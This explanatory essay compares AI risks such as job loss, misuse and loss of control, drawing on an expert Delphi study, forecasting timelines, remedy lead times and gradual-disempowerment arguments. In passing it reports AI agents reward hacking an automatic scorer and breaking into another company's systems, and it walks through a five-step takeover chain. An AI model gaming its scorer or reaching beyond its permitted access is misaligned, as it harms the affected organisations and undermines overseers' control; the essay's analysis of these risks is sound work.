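| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

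Eight other columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination, rights, democracy and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts were told to use the highest level that applied.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues identify five risks as the most severe.

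| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

The intervals show how much an average could have varied with a different sample of experts, not whether the panel is right. They also overlap a good deal, so the study is only weak evidence that dangerous capabilities rank above power centralisation.

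Job loss, misuse and loss of control do not correspond neatly to the study's categories. Misuse is spread across several, including weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, and disinformation. The closest category to job loss is "inequality and unemployment", which also covers worse working conditions. Loss of control has no category, but misalignment, one of its possible causes, does, with about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could do mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. It ranks first partly because it includes more kinds of disaster, which tends to raise a category's probability. Readers therefore cannot tell from that figure whether the panel feared misuse more than loss of control.

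### Mean severity and expected harm

Saeri and colleagues chose their top five by mean severity, which differs from expected harm in an important way. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation with an example. A risk with a 20 per cent chance of negligible harm, 30 per cent minor, 30 per cent substantial, 15 per cent severe and 5 per cent catastrophic scores

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

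In this sum, a catastrophe counts only five times as much as negligible harm, although it costs at least ten million times as much on the financial scale. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, and so does one that is equally likely to do negligible or catastrophic harm. But the first would cost at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion, or 500 times as much.

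This is why false information is in the top five and misalignment is not, even though misalignment has a higher chance of catastrophe (about 17 per cent against 12.8). The panel must have thought that false information would more reliably do harm in the middle of the scale. For a reader who cares mostly about the worst outcomes, the catastrophic probabilities are more useful, and misalignment ranks higher on them. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mistakenly reported that the five stood out for their higher probabilities.

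### What counts as a catastrophe

A larger problem is that the top level of the scale equates a million deaths with a loss of $100 billion. This implies a value of $100,000 per life, whereas regulators in rich countries commonly use values in the millions.

The $100 billion threshold for catastrophic harm is not very high for job loss. It equals one year's pay for two million people earning $50,000, or five years' pay for 400,000. It is also less than 1 per cent of the wages US employers pay each year, which exceed $10 trillion. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who made a similar point about the $1 million threshold for "substantial" harm. The panellist wrote that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 lost a year's work to AI, the damage would exceed that threshold even if everybody else was better off, and called the question "severely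 flawed" for this reason.

Costs that build up slowly can also reach the top level. One expert on discrimination doubted that sensible precautions could keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. The experts estimated how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", and some may have added up annual losses while others pictured a single disaster. Accumulated losses may be one reason so many of the 24 risks passed 10 per cent.

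Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their draft scale set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but they raised it after a trial with six experts because some risks already do more damage than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss has no level. They also concede that the entries within a level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

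The effect on a ranking could be large. Unemployment seems very unlikely to kill a million people within five years, whereas an engineered pandemic could. If the scale had counted only deaths, the figure for inequality and unemployment would probably have been close to zero, and the figure for weapons and cyberattacks would have fallen much less.

### Who scored which risk

The experts gave probabilities only for risks they said they had relevant knowledge of. 125 of them did so for misalignment, 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, 66 for inequality and unemployment, and 34 for environmental harm. This makes each estimate better informed but harder to compare with the others, because different groups of people produced them. If specialists tend to think their own subject is the most dangerous, and some fields attract more worried people than others, the ranking partly reflects which experts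 work in each field.

One question avoided this problem because all 272 experts saw the whole list and picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Loss of consensus reality, where people no longer share a common set of facts, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6 per cent. Neither competitive dynamics nor false information is among these five, though both were in the top five by severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity.

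If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent. The most popular choice got only a little over twice that, so the panel had no common first priority. The panel's answers best support the conclusions that weapons and cyberattacks belong near the top, since they rank high on every measure, and that power centralisation deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about misuse, jobs and rogue AI.

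The averages also hide disagreement among the experts, which Saeri and colleagues report was greatest over how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes. They list misalignment among the risks for which the lack of past cases makes that probability hardest to estimate. An average of 17 per cent could mean that most people said something near 17, or that a quarter said 50 per cent and the rest said 6. Some panellists expected misalignment to be unlikely but rapidly catastrophic, while others thought that existing kinds of AI have no goals of their own.

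The answers are also a year old. The panel finished in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its misalignment figure doesn't reflect the best-documented case so far.

### The second scenario

The experts also estimated the risks assuming that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks. The chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 points to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities, by 9 points to 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, by 10 points to 7 per cent for competitive dynamics, and by 8 points to 9 per cent for misalignment. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent. Environmental harm was at 12 per cent, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation was at 11 per cent, and so was inequality and unemployment.

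In this scenario, inequality and unemployment therefore ranks above misalignment, but the two risks are only two points apart, and the figure for unemployment depends heavily on the $100 billion threshold. The data don't show that governments should put most of their effort into jobs, on the grounds that ordinary precautions will deal with much of the danger from misaligned AI. Nor do they show that misalignment should come first, on the grounds that effort achieves most there.

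Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into the size of the falls. The experts may believe the risks that fell furthest are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun. A risk that starts higher also has further to fall. Their study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A higher starting point probably doesn't fully explain a larger fall, because power centralisation started slightly above competitive dynamics and fell by less. One panellist called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", since the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. But the scenario description was deliberately brief, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask which precautions would work or what they would cost. Their comparison shows that the experts expected precautions to help, but it doesn't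 measure how much they would help.

### Adding up the risks

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the risk estimates into a total chance of catastrophe, because the categories overlap and one disaster may set off another. A single AI-designed pathogen, for example, might count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and governance failure. The panel put 18 risks at 10 per cent or more. If each had exactly a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. Taking the panel's figures at face value, that chance must be at least 21.5 per cent, the highest single estimate, but the study does not establish how much higher it might be.

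The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk management frameworks would class a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require precautions. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, compared the figures with the risks people accept from nuclear power and aviation. These comparisons fairly show how little risk society normally tolerates, but they are less convincing as a reason to use 10 per cent as a dividing line between AI risks. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a dam or an aircraft partly from records of past failures, whereas Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe. They also accept that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the line.

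### Forecasts with a stricter definition

Participants in forecasting tournaments, who assign probabilities to future events, have given far lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their own panel's highest estimate is about 60 times the top of that range.

Much of the gap comes from different definitions of a catastrophe. One of the tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths, while the Delphi panel used one million deaths or a large enough financial loss. Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, and the answers agreed to within a factor of ten. This suggests that forecasters and AI specialists disagree less than the tournament figures imply.

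Some of the gap probably comes from who is making the estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. They add that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The superforecasters' record is a reason to trust them, but it is based on questions that were answered within a few years, none of which concerned the end of civilisation.

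A lower probability need not mean a lower rank, because the stricter definition also raises the severity. If the panel's 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks is treated as the chance of a disaster with a million deaths, the expected toll is 210,000. A 0.35 per cent chance of 800 million deaths gives an expected toll of 2.8 million, more than 13 times as many, while a 0.01 per cent chance gives only 80,000. These figures are crude, since each is based on the smallest disaster that meets its definition, but they show that the tournament range is wide enough to put the most extreme disasters either well above or well below the catastrophic ones. The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 35, and in the invented example a factor of 20 was enough to move loss of control from first place to last.

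### The chain of steps

Sceptics can argue more directly for a lower probability of extinction by listing everything that would have to happen first. In Breakthrough Journal, two long-standing critics of environmental doom-saying, who claim no special knowledge of AI, urge people to examine "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes" and the mathematics behind precise-looking estimates.

One such pathway might have five steps. Somebody builds an AI system far more capable than people. The system has goals its developers did not intend. They fail to notice, or fail to correct it. It gains enough power that nobody can stop it. Finally, it uses that power in a way that kills everyone. Each step may seem as likely as not, but the probability of all five is

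0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125

or about 3 per cent. With ten such steps the probability would be about 0.1 per cent. This is a useful discipline, because a vivid story feels more probable the more detail it contains, whereas each added detail can only make it less so.

One reply is that the steps are correlated. Multiplying the figures is correct only if each is the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If developers have overlooked a serious flaw in a very capable system, there is probably poor oversight and strong pressure to move fast, which make the later steps more likely too. If the first step has a probability of 50 per cent and each of the other four has a probability of 80 per cent once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20 per cent.

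The Hugging Face case gives some support to this reply, since the three conditions the UN panel identified occurred together. However, one case cannot establish a correlation. Correlation can also support the sceptics, because an early failure can frighten people into taking more care and so make the next step less likely, as seems to have happened at OpenAI.

Another reply is that loss of control may come about by several routes. Four independent routes with a 3.125 per cent chance each would give a total of about 12 per cent. Some proposed routes leave out most of the steps above. *Gradual disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), cited by Saeri and colleagues, argues that power is spread widely today partly because economies and states need people's work and consent. If AI removes that need, strikes, consumer choice and votes may lose their force, and humanity could lose control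 of its future without any system hiding its goals or breaking out of a test. On this view, widespread job loss is one way loss of control could come about, so ranking the two against each other makes less sense.

The number of steps is also rather arbitrary. A sceptic can lower the result by splitting one step into three. A pessimist can reverse the method by listing five safeguards that must all hold for humanity to survive, giving each a 50 per cent chance, and concluding that the probability of survival is 3 per cent. Because the same arithmetic can make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely, the 3 per cent figure deserves little weight by itself. The chain is more useful for finding which step two people disagree about.

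Breakthrough Journal's disagreement begins at the second step. Its two writers call misalignment an incoherent idea because people apply it both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores instructions and hacks a website. This complaint about loose usage is fair, and it applies to the Delphi study's definition, which refers to the goals of "designers or users". It matters less once the definition specifies whose intentions count, because a model that helps a terrorist is doing what its user wants but what its developer tried to prevent.

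They also argue that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards, since every prominent incident involved models under test. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary chatbots are about to escape. It is less reassuring about laboratories, because they will keep testing more capable models, and agents reached a real company during a test in July 2026.

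The final step in the five-step chain, that everyone dies, may be the weakest. A Breakthrough Journal article describes a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that tried to rule out ways in which AI might cause extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. The article concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. Dropping the requirement that everyone dies doubles the chain's probability to about 6 per cent. Much of the severity remains for someone who counts only people now alive, but most of it may disappear for a longtermist, unless the survivors have permanently lost power over their future.

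### How improbable is improbable enough

Even a sceptic who carefully multiplies a risk's probability by its severity gets an expected harm above zero. Price's rule in *Big bang, low bar* is that the worse an outcome is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. More exactly, if a risk deserves attention whenever its expected harm exceeds some amount T, then it deserves attention whenever its probability exceeds T divided by its severity.

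If the threshold T is 1 unit and the severities are those in the invented example, job loss reaches the threshold at a probability of 10 per cent, misuse at 1 per cent, and loss of control at 0.01 per cent. At a probability of 0.05 per cent, loss of control ranks last of the three but still deserves attention, because that is five times the probability it needs.

The obvious objection is that the rule can justify acting on any alarming story. Somebody who cannot show that a disaster is likely can always describe a worse one, until even a tiny probability is enough. Philosophers call an extreme case of this "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an unimaginably large reward. However little you believe him, he can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Almost everyone thinks you should refuse, so something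 must be wrong with multiplying when probabilities are tiny and stakes have no upper limit.

Part of the answer is that the more extreme a claim is, the less probable we should consider it. A stranger who promises a billion dollars is less believable than one who promises ten dollars, and if his credibility falls as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise doesn't raise the expected payoff. Scenarios that favor opposite policies can also cancel out. We can imagine a powerful AI killing everyone about as easily as we can imagine a ban on powerful AI leaving humanity without the vaccine it needs in a future pandemic. If imagination is the only support for either scenario, we shouldn't base a budget on either one.

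These replies limit Price's rule to cases where the probability rests on something other than how frightening the outcome would be. The comparison between loss of control and Pascal's mugging had some force in 2023, but it has less now that some of the early steps have occurred. Estimates of 0.35 per cent by 2030, or 3 per cent for a whole chain, are also far above the minute probabilities that make the mugging absurd, and people routinely insure their houses against risks of that size. The objection still applies to scenarios for which nobody can offer a mechanism. Breakthrough Journal finds one in the RAND study, which considered it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing very potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The journal asks why an AI that could take over that much industry unnoticed could not simply build more warheads.

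## Time horizon and the date by which work must start

Multiplying probability by severity leaves out time. Two disasters that are equally likely and equally bad get the same score even if one is due in 2028 and the other in 2048, and most people would then deal with the nearer one first. That can be a mistake, because some remedies take much longer than others. For each harm there is a last date on which work can start and still finish in time:

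latest start date = arrival date − lead time

If a harm will arrive in 2030 and its remedy takes two years, work on the remedy can wait until 2028. If another harm will arrive in 2040 but its remedy takes 15 years, work should start by 2025. At the end of 2026, the second harm is more urgent even though it is further away, because its start date has already passed.

A late start is not always a disaster. If work on the 2040 harm begins in 2027, the remedy will be ready in 2042, and people will be exposed for two years. The formula gives the order in which to start work, but not how much to spend. A harm with an early start date might need a few researchers for a decade, while one with a later date might need a billion dollars all at once.

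### How long the remedies take

Every few months, forecasters publish new estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, but hardly anyone seems to publish estimates of how long the remedies would take to put in place. Past programmes give a rough idea of that time for job loss and misuse, but very little idea for loss of control.

Governments can send money fairly quickly to people who lose their jobs. In March 2020 the US Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits within weeks of the first pandemic closures. Rebuilding a benefit system takes much longer. Britain announced Universal Credit in 2010, took the first claims in 2013, and was still moving people onto it from older benefits in 2025. A retraining course may take only a year or two, but it has to prepare people for jobs that will still exist when they finish, and nobody knows which jobs those are. Starting early could mean training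 thousands of people for work that AI takes over next.

Lead times for defences against misuse vary even within one field. A software company can often fix a security flaw within days, but hospitals and power companies may keep old equipment for years because replacing it is expensive. In biology, the obvious precedent is the COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily quick and depended on decades of earlier research, but more than a million people had died by then.

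Alignment research has the least certain lead time, because nobody knows what a finished solution would look like. OpenAI published the racing-game example in 2016, and ten years later its agents broke into another company while trying to satisfy an automatic scorer. At the level of effort the problem received, the lead time is evidently more than a decade, with no known upper limit.

Some of the slowest work may be diplomatic. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying what each side does about rapid gains in AI capability. IFP says the aim is to create "option value". Preparing early would make a later treaty quicker to conclude without committing either country to sign one.

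### When the harms might arrive

Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach some level of ability, and rarely when loss of control or mass unemployment will occur. Readers infer the dates of those harms from the ability forecasts.

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both were surprised by how quickly AI coding agents improved over the winter.

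In August the AI Futures Project added a simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that engineers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

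and gives a date around May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting point. Kokotajlo regards a present speed-up of 1.04 times as roughly the lowest plausible figure. With that figure the gain has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes about 44 months and moves the date to spring 2030.

Two other methods, based on task length and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. Since August, their forecasts have also assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down.

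The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and superforecasters, gets much later dates. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which this would happen if it did. The median excludes futures in which the panel does not agree by then, so it is earlier than an unconditional date would be. Such questions are easy to misreport, and a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for correcting its description of an earlier one.

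Sentinel, a team of forecasters, gives a range of 2028 to 2050 for the arrival of superintelligence, with a median of 2039, assuming no slowdown or catastrophe.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Sentinel | Superintelligence, if nothing slows AI down | 2039 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Panel agrees that AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2050 |

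The difference in milestones does not explain the whole spread. Superintelligence is a more demanding milestone than AGI, yet Sentinel expects it 11 years before the panel expects agreement on AGI. Choosing one expert to believe would not remove the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

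Neither group has an especially good record on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests. The AI Futures Project overestimated progress, and now estimates that AI has advanced at only 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviewed five kinds of expert and concluded that none of their forecasts seemed especially reliable, though every group had shortened its estimates in recent years.

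### How the choice of forecast changes the order

These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose serious misuse will arrive in 2030 and its remedy takes four years, while mass job loss will arrive in 2032 and its remedy takes five. Suppose also that alignment research needs 15 years, and that loss of control becomes a serious danger when AI reaches the level in a given forecast. For Kokotajlo, the most relevant level is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 post, put Kokotajlo's median for reaching that level less than two and a half years away, so early 2029 at the latest.

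| Harm | Arrival | Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2030 | 4 years | 2026 |
| Job loss | 2032 | 5 years | 2027 |
| Loss of control, on Kokotajlo's date | 2029 | 15 years | 2014 |
| Loss of control, on Sentinel's date | 2039 | 15 years | 2024 |
| Loss of control, on the panel's date | 2050 | 15 years | 2035 |

Loss of control ranks first using Kokotajlo's date or Sentinel's, and last using the panel's. The ranking depends just as much on the lead times, which are invented. Even if the danger arrives in 2050, loss of control still ranks first if alignment research needs more than 24 years.

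The table also keeps the other two arrival dates fixed, which is unrealistic, because AI that can match top experts would probably cause mass job loss as well. If job loss and loss of control both arrive in 2050, work on jobs can wait until 2045, and loss of control moves up to second place, behind misuse. When two harms arrive together, work on the one with the longer lead time has to start first, whatever the date. Someone who expects advanced AI to bring most of these harms at once therefore has more reason to find out how long the remedies take than to argue about forecasts.

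Nobody can now act on a start date of 2014. The remaining choices are to find a quicker remedy, accept a partial one, or delay the risk's arrival. Kokotajlo favours delay, which he told Axios' *First look* (2026) "gives society more time to prepare".

Planning around a median date is risky because the harm has an even chance of occurring sooner. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives the automated coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. If he is right, a safeguard that is needed before the automated coder arrives but is finished in January 2030 has a 60 per cent chance of being too late. A cautious planner would set the start date by subtracting the lead time from a date before which the harm has only a small chance of occurring.

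### Irreversible harms

Acting late matters much more when the damage is permanent. Suppose two possible harms would each do 10 units of damage a year for ten years. Each has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and in a year everyone will know whether it is. A precaution against either costs 20 units.

If the precaution still works after the harm has begun, waiting is cheaper. Half the time waiting costs nothing, and half the time it costs a year's damage plus the precaution:

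0.5 × (10 + 20) = 15 units

In this example, both harms would do 100 units of damage if they were real and nobody acted, and acting now against either would lose 20 units. Only action against the reversible harm can safely wait. The precaution against the other harm works only beforehand. If that harm has a 50% chance of being real, waiting loses an average of 0.5 × 100 = 50 units, compared with 20 for acting now. The same reasoning applies to precautions that are hard to reverse. If safety rules permanently entrenched today's leading AI companies, as Lazar and colleagues feared, that would be a reason to wait for better evidence before adopting them.

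Job loss may become harder to reverse with time, though it seems the most reversible of the three harms. Firms can rehire and governments can raise benefits, but neither gives a worker back the years without a job. If firms expect AI to do a kind of work soon, they have less reason to train people for it, and students have less reason to learn it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this "anticipatory disinvestment". After enough years of it, an employer who wanted to rehire people might not find any with the skills.

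The harm from misuse ranges from fully reversible to permanent. A bank can refund a fraud victim, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again or recall a virus that has begun to spread. Jeff Alstott, one of five researchers on a RAND panel, said that the possible resurrection of smallpox keeps him up at night, because AI could supply knowledge that used to be hard to get. The case for starting work early is therefore stronger for severe biological misuse than for fraud, even though fraud is already common.

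The panel split over whether AI could do irreversible harm to humanity as a whole. Alstott and Benjamin Boudreaux thought it posed an existential risk, Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra thought it did not, and Edward Geist was unsure. Welburn's worst case was a society in which the owners of AI hold all the wealth and make all the decisions. He considered this temporary but said it could bring "generations of harm", which would mean that most of the people harmed would not live to see any recovery.

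### The case against planning far ahead

Long lead times favour early work only if people can plan usefully for a distant harm. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues doubt that they can in their Noema essay, *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They support forecasting AI's near future but argue that further ahead "the unknowns grow exponentially, which makes planning around such forecasts impractical". If each year could turn out in just two ways, there would be eight possible futures after three years and 32,768 after 15, and a plan designed for one of those 32,768 would almost certainly be wasted.

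Richards and colleagues also expect plenty of warning. They argue that before an AI system could do without humans, machines would have to run mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories on their own. Each major step towards that would be a "checkpoint" where people could see the danger growing and intervene. Until then, they want governments to concentrate on harms that researchers have already documented, because attention and money are limited. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, a known danger on which the world spends relatively little.

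A warning helps only if it comes early enough for the remedy to be ready in time. If full automation is 20 years away when the first checkpoint is reached, a remedy that takes 15 years can start then. If full automation is only five years away, the same remedy will be ten years late. The essay's argument therefore depends on the claim that automating the economy will take a long time. That may be true, since robots have improved more slowly than software. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need an automated economy, so the checkpoints would give less warning of smaller losses of control than of extinction.

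Uncertainty about the future does not shorten the time needed to develop a remedy, and the harm could still arrive early. It does rule out detailed planning for a single scenario. A reliable way to detect when an AI system is deceiving its users would be valuable in thousands of those 32,768 futures, and Richards and colleagues themselves support research on detecting manipulative behaviour. Their asteroid comparison also supports modest early spending on the remedies that take longest to develop. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid that posed no threat, to test whether it could change the asteroid's course. Testing such a method takes years, so waiting for a dangerous asteroid might leave too little time. Modest early spending is compatible with the essay's main conclusion that extinction by AI should not be one of the world's top priorities.

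### Harms that build up without a date

The start-date formula assumes that a harm arrives at a particular moment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an existential catastrophe might not. She contrasts the usual "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust until an event causes a permanent collapse that a healthier society would have avoided.

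Her example, set in 2040, combines manipulation, cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, too fast for workers to move into other occupations. None of these harms would end civilisation alone, but each makes it harder to deal with the others. On this view, people who work on present harms are also working on existential risk.

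For a harm of this kind, the relevant date is when society becomes too weak to recover, which may be long before it collapses. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses four a year, and can no longer recover from a serious shock once it falls below 40. It reaches that level after 15 years, so a remedy that takes ten years must start within five, even if the shock that causes the collapse comes 30 years from now. A partial remedy that halved the rate of loss from the start would delay the threshold to year 30.

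Nobody has measurements like these. Kasirzadeh suggests that expert judgement and regular monitoring could help set a threshold, but does not try to set one. Without a threshold, her hypothesis gives a reason to act early on present harms, but no latest date by which work on any of them must start.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a more specific route from job loss to loss of control, in which people lose their influence once institutions no longer need their work. Workers have received around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. That income lets them spend as consumers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

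If AI takes over most work, wages shrink, and consumers' influence shrinks with them. A government that raises its money from AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to push politics and culture towards more automation, which weakens the institutions that might have stopped them. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible.

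The argument affects the choice of remedy as well as the start date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar path, in which displaced workers cannot afford basic needs, and recommends managing AI's integration into society and ensuring those needs are met. Generous benefits would meet those needs. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably on government payments and still lose their say in how the economy develops. Benefits would not prevent that loss, and might hide it. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, so the lead time for stopping it is unknown.

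Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describe societies moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He points out that people respond to what they believe is coming. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money, and fear of AI could likewise produce protest, new laws or violent conflict well before AI can do what people fear.

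Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that companies would use their growing economic power to weaken the resistance. But they do not estimate which would be stronger, and the hostility to data centres in 2026 suggests that opposition can form early. If Jedlička is right, the slow loss of control may never happen, or may take much longer. The conflict over it could start sooner than either scenario allows, so work on institutions for settling disputes about AI might need to start first.

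### Four meanings of "near-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers on AI use "near-term" and "long-term" to make four distinctions. These concern capabilities (whether a problem comes from today's systems or from much more advanced ones), impacts (whether the effects on society are immediate or far off), certainty (how well people understand the problem) and extremity (how large the problem could be).

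The harms in this dispute differ in how soon they could begin, when their effects would arrive, how certain they are and how severe they would be. The Hugging Face break-in was near-term in every sense, since existing systems caused it, the effects were immediate, investigators documented it and the damage was limited. Gradual disempowerment could begin with systems not much better than today's, but its worst effects are distant, speculative and extreme. An engineered pandemic might come soon and still be uncertain and extreme.

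Mixing up these meanings has led people to answer arguments that nobody made. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni challenged the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not require superintelligence to be imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important the problem is and whether work on it now could achieve anything. The AI researcher Andrew Ng addressed the second question more directly when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that nobody can work productively on a problem so far from present experience. This is a claim about tractability, though it is easy to mistake for a forecast.

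Prunkl and Whittlestone also warn that the two labels lead researchers to neglect the distant effects of AI systems that already exist. The hiring gap for young workers may have such an effect. If firms hire fewer beginners now, they could run short of experienced staff in ten or 20 years, and new recruits would then need years to gain that experience.

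## Tractability, neglectedness and the value of an extra dollar

Spending another million dollars on a severe, likely and imminent harm can still be a poor use of money, because nobody knows how to reduce the harm or because many well-funded people are already trying. The latest start date for a remedy is therefore not enough to decide how much to spend on it, or whether more money would achieve anything. Donors who want to compare harms by how much good extra money would do usually use a framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness.

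The framework comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and arithmetic to try to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created it, according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours then worked with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to express it mathematically, and *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* credits Owen Cotton-Barratt in particular.

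### The formula

In the informal version, as Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* explains, a problem is more promising the more important, tractable and neglected it is. Using this as a checklist invites double counting. A problem that few people work on often looks tractable because the easy work is still undone, so it can earn credit for the same fact twice. The mathematical version avoids this by defining the factors so that their product is what a donor wants to know:

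good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

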